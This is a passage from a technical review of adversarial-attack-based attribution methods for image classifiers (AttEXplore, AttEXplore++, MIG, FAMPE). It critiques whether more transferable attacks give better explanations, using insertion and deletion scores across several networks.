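In its own comparison, Local Attribution had insertion scores 0.10 to 0.26 higher than AttEXplore on all four networks. This fits the view that an explanation should stay close to the image, but the method also adds targeted attacks towards other classes, which could account for some of the gain. A smaller neighbourhood did not always help. On Inception-v3, the insertion score was highest at s = 10, which allows twice as much change as the default, and fell as larger values of s shrank the neighbourhood. The paper's pseudocode also uses s for the number of target classes, so this test may have changed that number too.

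A direct comparison would need only one attack per image. The researcher would record the crossing step s, compute one map from the steps up to s and another from the whole run, and score both. The maps would share a model, attack and step size, so any difference between them would come from the iterations after success.

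## Whether more transferable attacks give better explanations

Zhu and colleagues argue in the December 2024 preprint on AttEXplore++ that continuing an attack after it succeeds allows an attribution built from its path to extend beyond the decisions of a single model. They say the extra steps make an adversarial example more transferable, meaning more likely to fool other models, and that highly transferable examples reveal weaknesses in features that different models share.

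The first premise is true of some attacks but not others. In the late-start experiment, continuing with RAP steps raised transfer considerably, but continuing with ordinary momentum steps did not. The second premise is plausible, but an example can also transfer for reasons largely unrelated to shared features. Mao and colleagues' random perturbations caused many errors on commercial services without using any model's gradients.

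Even if both premises held, the conclusion would not follow, because a map can become more general by becoming less faithful to the model it is meant to explain. Every gradient in the map still comes from the attacked model. Suppose two models both recognise cats by their faces, but the first also relies on a watermark and the second on the ears. A map of the first model that showed only shared features would leave out the watermark, which is what someone checking that model most needs to find.

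In *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) cite what appears to be the published version of the preprint, *Improving attribution through transferable adversarial attacks* (*Pattern Recognition*, 2026). They retested the original AttEXplore but not its extension, AttEXplore++, so their results are only indirect evidence about the extension.

### Nine attacks in one framework

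In the preprint, Zhu and colleagues kept AttEXplore's framework but changed the attack that supplies the gradients. They tested nine attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and five models, including two vision transformers, MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16. The table gives the insertion scores (higher is better), and the last column averages them over the five models.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MaxViT-T | ViT-B/16 | Average |
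|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM (I-FGSM) | 0.4056 | 0.2713 | 0.2162 | 0.4567 | 0.3555 | 0.341 |
| PGD | 0.4069 | 0.3015 | 0.2422 | 0.5403 | 0.3669 | 0.372 |
| MIM (momentum) | 0.4186 | 0.2855 | 0.2241 | 0.4065 | 0.3255 | 0.332 |
| DIM (random resizing) | 0.4315 | 0.3265 | 0.2424 | 0.3960 | 0.3598 | 0.351 |
| SIA (random transformations) | 0.3952 | 0.2867 | 0.2107 | 0.4545 | 0.3610 | 0.342 |
| SI-NIM (scaled copies) | 0.4601 | 0.3398 | 0.2762 | 0.4154 | 0.3570 | 0.370 |
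| TIM (shifted copies) | 0.4366 | 0.3511 | 0.2736 | 0.4116 | 0.3868 | 0.372 |
| MIG (integrated gradients) | 0.5335 | 0.4348 | 0.3494 | 0.5251 | 0.4977 | 0.468 |
| GRA (nearby gradients) | 0.4968 | 0.4377 | 0.3257 | 0.6363 | 0.4096 | 0.461 |

According to the preprint's discussion, MIG scores best on ResNet-50 and GRA on ViT-B/16, but its table shows the reverse.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that stronger transferability plays a key role in improving attribution. But they did not measure how well any of the nine attacks transferred, and without MIG and GRA, the attribution scores fit the conclusion poorly. SIA was designed for transfer, but it scored below plain BIM on three of the five models. Momentum improved transfer in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, but in Zhu and colleagues' experiments it lowered the average insertion score from 0.341 to 0.332.

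PGD, which only adds a random start to BIM, beat BIM on all five models, matched TIM on average and beat MIG on MaxViT-T. So the random start, which has no particular connection to transfer, helped more consistently than several changes meant to improve it.

The deletion scores, for which lower is better, fit the conclusion even less well. MIM, DIM, TIM and SIA all did worse than BIM on every model. On Inception-v3, for example, BIM scored 0.0437 and MIM 0.0604. Of the attacks designed for transfer, only GRA did better than BIM on all five models.

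An earlier test in the AttEXplore paper gave a similar result for momentum. Momentum's insertion scores on Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were 0.3980, 0.2606 and 0.2137, almost the same as the 0.3959, 0.2584 and 0.2121 of a variant labelled "NoAttack". AttEXplore's own attack, which adds noise to the image's frequencies, did much better, at 0.4644, 0.4021 and 0.3097.

AttEXplore++ is the framework with whichever attack scores best on each model. The next table compares it with the original AttEXplore and with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image and does not attack the model.

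| Model | AttEXplore insertion | AttEXplore++ insertion | SmoothGrad insertion | AttEXplore deletion | AttEXplore++ deletion | SmoothGrad deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.4614 | 0.5335 | 0.2933 | 0.0288 | 0.0496 | 0.0206 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.4116 | 0.4377 | 0.2330 | 0.0310 | 0.0353 | 0.0180 |
| VGG-16 | 0.3032 | 0.3494 | 0.1407 | 0.0206 | 0.0239 | 0.0134 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.5882 | 0.6368 | 0.6432 | 0.1293 | 0.1750 | 0.1119 |
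| ViT-B/16 | 0.4724 | 0.4977 | 0.4282 | 0.0610 | 0.0795 | 0.0346 |

AttEXplore++ improved insertion and worsened deletion on every model. On MaxViT-T, SmoothGrad beat it on both scores, although Zhu and colleagues describe AttEXplore++ as superior on all five models. They also chose each model's attack using the same scores they reported. This probably made little difference where one attack led by a wide margin, but GRA and MIG were only 0.003 apart on ResNet-50.

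### Other explanations for MIG's lead

The case for a link between transferability and explanation quality rests largely on MIG and GRA. Ma, Li and colleagues introduced momentum integrated gradients (MIG) in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*. At each iteration, MIG computes integrated gradients for the current image, using 20 points on the line from a black image to the current one. It then uses these in place of the ordinary gradient in the momentum update.

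MIG transfers well. With the vision transformer DeiT-S as the surrogate, Ma and colleagues found that an iterative attack with momentum fooled the larger transformer ViT-L 61.5% of the time. Replacing the attack's gradients with integrated gradients raised this to 86.3%. With Inception-v4 as the surrogate, the same change raised the success rate from 16.8% to 50.3%.

But integrated gradients is itself an attribution method, so using it inside AttEXplore could improve the map even if the attack fooled no other model. However, ordinary integrated gradients scored only 0.2274 for insertion on Inception-v3 in the preprint, less than half of MIG's 0.5335. So either the attack's path contributes something, or the framework makes better use of integrated gradients.

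One difference is the treatment of signs. In AttEXplore, the step for pixel value i is η · sign(gᵢ), where η is the step size and gᵢ is the averaged gradient. Multiplying the step by the same gradient gives

η · sign(gᵢ) · gᵢ = η · |gᵢ|

so no pixel value ever gets a negative score. Suppose integrated gradients gives one pixel −0.03 and another +0.001. A ranking that keeps the signs puts the second pixel first, whereas adding up sizes puts the first pixel well ahead. If MIG's steps follow the sign of the quantity that the framework adds up, its map also ranks pixels by size, and this alone could change the insertion score considerably.

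Scores for the saliency map, the simplest gradient method, show how much such details may matter. On Inception-v3, the saliency map scored 0.3974 in the AttEXplore paper and 0.1976 in the AttEXplore++ preprint, while integrated gradients scored almost the same in both (0.2268 and 0.2274). Neither paper explains the discrepancy. The cause may be that one used the size of the gradient and the other used its signed value.

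Averaging could be another advantage. MIG combines 20 gradients per step, GRA uses gradients at random nearby points, and AttEXplore averages over 20 noisy copies. But AttEXplore's insertion score fell only slightly with one copy per step instead of 20, from 0.4644 to 0.4536 on Inception-v3 and from 0.4022 to 0.3841 on ResNet-50. Even the one-copy version combines ten different noisy gradients, because the attack takes ten steps. The kind of noise may matter more than the number of copies.

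Yavari and colleagues directly tested how the kind of noise affects explanations. AttEXplore took its frequency noise from an attack designed for transfer, and this noise affects all frequencies alike. FAMPE, the method from Yavari and colleagues, treats low frequencies, which carry broad shapes, separately from high ones, which carry edges and texture. A weight α between 0 and 1 sets the balance, with higher values giving more weight to low frequencies. The best single value was 0.1 for MaxViT-T, 0.4 for Inception-v3, 0.7 for ResNet-50 and 0.8 for VGG-16 and ViT-B/16. On MaxViT-T, the best balance raised the insertion score from 0.3829 to 0.4419.

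These differences suggest that a good map depends at least partly on fitting the perturbation to the model being explained. If the main benefit came from features that all models share, we might expect one balance to suit most of them. This is only indirect evidence, because Yavari and colleagues did not measure how the balance affects transfer.

Ma and colleagues give two reasons for expecting integrated gradients to transfer between models. The first is implementation invariance, which means that two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical attributions. But two such networks also have identical ordinary gradients, so this property cannot explain why integrated gradients transfer better. In practice, the surrogate and the black-box model also don't have identical outputs for every input. The second reason is that integrated gradients look more alike across models than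 ordinary gradients do, which they illustrate with example images.

A researcher could separate the effects of the path and the gradients by running both I-FGSM and MIG and computing two maps from each path, one with ordinary gradients and one with integrated gradients. If transferability helps, the MIG path should give better maps with either kind of gradient. If integrated gradients help, they should improve the map on either path. The AttEXplore paper already allows for this, since it describes using either the attack's own gradient at each step or a new one computed at the current image.

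### The budget as a stand-in for extra steps

None of these experiments varies only the number of post-success iterations. The closest test in the AttEXplore++ preprint sets ε to 8, 16 and 24 for the original AttEXplore and for the versions with PGD and SIA.

When an attack takes T steps of size ε/T, a larger budget ε usually means more steps after success. Suppose the attack takes ten steps and an image crosses the boundary once its pixel values have moved by 4.8 levels. With ε = 8, each step is 0.8 levels, so the image crosses at step 6 and four steps remain. With ε = 24, each step is 2.4 levels, so it crosses at step 2 and eight steps remain. The final perturbation is also up to three times as large, so any change in the attribution map could come from the perturbation's size instead of the extra steps.

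The results are mixed. In most cases, insertion rose and deletion fell as ε increased, but the original AttEXplore got worse on the three convolutional networks. The AttEXplore paper, however, had found that insertion rose with ε on the same networks. On ResNet-50, for example, it reported insertion of 0.3962 at ε = 8, 0.4071 at 24 and 0.4197 at 48.

In AttEXplore's formula, ε sets the strength of the noise added to each copy of the image, not the limit on the perturbation. The step size is a separate setting. Raising ε therefore changes where AttEXplore samples gradients but does not necessarily add steps after the attack succeeds. For this reason, the two versions of this test cannot show whether longer attacks produce better explanations.

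### What insertion and deletion scores measure

The insertion test starts from an uninformative image, such as a blank or blurred one, and restores the original pixels. The score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence during this process. The table shows a cat picture with two maps.

| Share of pixels restored | Confidence with map A | Confidence with map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
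| 25% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives map A a score of 0.72 and map B a score of 0.45. Map A is better at finding pixels that are enough to restore the model's decision. A map can do well on insertion but badly on deletion. For example, if a model can recognise a cat from either the face or the tail, restoring the face brings the label back, but removing only the face changes little.

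Both scores depend only on how the attributions rank the pixels. A map that gives three pixels attributions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gets the same scores as one that gives them 9, 0.2 and 0.1. Iterations after success can therefore greatly enlarge some attributions without changing the insertion score, as long as the ranking stays the same.

The confidence also comes from the model the map is meant to explain. A high insertion score for a ResNet-50 map is evidence about ResNet-50, and the score would be just as high even if no other model used those pixels. To test the cross-model claim, a researcher could rank the pixels with the ResNet-50 map and measure confidence on VGG-16. Neither paper by Zhu and colleagues reports such a test.

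A common criticism of the deletion score is that removing pixels produces images unlike anything the model saw in training, so its confidence may fall for reasons unrelated to the importance of those pixels. Zhu et al. and Yavari et al. both respond by treating insertion as the main score and deletion as secondary. This favours AttEXplore++, which improves only the insertion score. The response is also incomplete, because images early on an insertion curve are still missing most of their pixels and are just as unnatural.

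The scores also depend heavily on the test procedure. AttEXplore's insertion score on MaxViT-T was 0.5882 in the AttEXplore++ preprint but 0.3829 when Yavari and colleagues tested it on their own sample of 1,000 images. This gap is larger than the gap between any two of the three methods in the MaxViT-T comparison above. Yavari and colleagues point to differences in the images, the number of points on the curve, the starting image and the preprocessing, none of which are standardised. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, though differences within one paper can still be informative.

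A method can also raise its score without producing a map that people would consider better. One version of FAMPE uses a shortened insertion test to choose the frequency balance for each image. Yavari and colleagues checked the maps against boxes people had drawn around the main object. The last two columns give the share of images in which the map's highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box.

| Model | AttEXplore insertion | FAMPE insertion | AttEXplore peak in box | FAMPE peak in box |
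|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxViT-T | 0.3829 | 0.4764 | 64.4% | 72.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.5316 | 0.5541 | 89.4% | 87.1% |

On MaxViT-T, both measures improved. On Inception-v3, insertion rose, but the peak landed on the object less often. Yavari and colleagues do not conclude that insertion is wrong, because the boxes show only where the object is. The model may rely on something outside them, such as the water around a boat, and a faithful map should then highlight the water. They recommend checking any method tuned on insertion against a second, independent measure.

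The limits of the scores are easier to see in medical images. In *Applicability study of AI attribution methods for ophthalmic image classification*, Yavari, Schmoll et al. (2026) trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease and retinal fluid in scans, with accuracies of 94% and 98%. AGI and AttEXplore scored similarly well, but AttEXplore highlighted clinically meaningful structures more consistently in diseased eyes. The scores were less informative for healthy eyes, where the evidence is the absence of damage across the whole scan, which no small group of pixels can establish. The comparison of highlighted structures relies on visual judgement because the scans had no pixel-level labels.

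A different measure, infidelity, captures how poorly a map predicts the change in the model's output when the input changes, so lower is better. In the AttEXplore paper, AttEXplore scored 0.671 on ResNet-50 and a plain saliency map scored 0.696. On VGG-16, AttEXplore scored 0.600, worse than BIG at 0.498 and the saliency map at 0.499. The saliency map uses only the gradient at the original image, so by this measure, following an attack for ten steps brought little or no benefit.

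### Attributions as an explanation of transfer

Attribution maps can also help explain why attacks transfer. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared ordinary models with adversarially trained ones. They used MIG with a budget of 16 levels to attack both versions of four network designs, then tested the attacked images on both versions of eight larger designs. The table gives the black-box models' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked images, so lower figures mean stronger transfer.

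| Surrogates | Adversarially trained black-box models | Ordinary black-box models |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Examples from adversarially trained surrogates transferred better to both groups, by about 35 percentage points for other adversarially trained models but only 6 for ordinary ones. Comparing the two columns is less reliable because the groups may differ in accuracy before the attack. Accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 50% to 72% across the 36 designs that Awad and colleagues trained adversarially.

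To explain the advantage, they computed integrated gradients for two versions of DenseNet-121 on an image of an ostrich. The adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and patches of background. They infer that adversarial training leads models to use meaningful features that many models share, and that attacks on those features are therefore more likely to transfer.

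This supports the premise that transferable examples exploit shared features, but the evidence is thin. It consists of a few example maps, with no measure of how similar the attributions are across all pairs of models. The attack also isn't independent of the explanation, because MIG uses integrated gradients to choose its steps. A fairer test would be to repeat the comparison with an attack that uses ordinary gradients, or to check whether pairs of models with more similar maps also have higher transfer.

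Some of their results also complicate the idea of a shared feature. Attacks on an ordinary DenseNet-121 transferred well to an ordinary DenseNet-201, and the two networks' maps overlapped visibly. An attack can therefore transfer by exploiting texture that one family of networks relies on, rather than a feature that all models use. A map computed from that attack's path would apply to that family at most.

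The experiment varied the surrogate's training but not the attack's length, so it doesn't show how added iterations affect an attribution map. It does suggest that an attacker who wants to reach shared features may do better to choose another surrogate than to add iterations.

### What to report about the path

An analyst who explains a model with an attack-path attribution should report the total number of steps and each image's crossing step, since an average would hide the differences between images. As with DI-FGSM, the label at each step should come from the plain image. The analyst should also report the step size and the budget, which affect when the crossing happens, and separately count the images that never cross.

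The map should then have two parts, one from the steps up to the crossing and one from the steps after it, with each part's share of the total attribution stated. If both parts rank the pixels in nearly the same order, continuing the attack hardly changed the explanation, even if the second part makes up most of the total. If the rankings differ, a combined map would hide the difference.

If the crossing comes at step 3 of 10, the first map combines three gradients and the second combines seven, so the second may look cleaner only because it averages more gradients. To compare the maps fairly, the analyst could compute both from three gradients, or use smaller steps before the crossing so that there are as many gradients before it as after. A framework that accepts different update strategies, such as *ABE* (2025), could also make it easier to change the attack's rule only after the crossing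 and see whether the second map improves.

Showing that the later steps make an explanation more general also requires results from other models. These should include the transfer success rate at the crossing and at the end of the run, and insertion scores for both maps on models that the attack did not use. For example, the map up to the crossing might score 0.40 on the explained model and 0.25 on another, while the map from the later steps scores 0.44 and 0.20. The later steps would then explain the first model better and the second worse, even if the final image fooled both.
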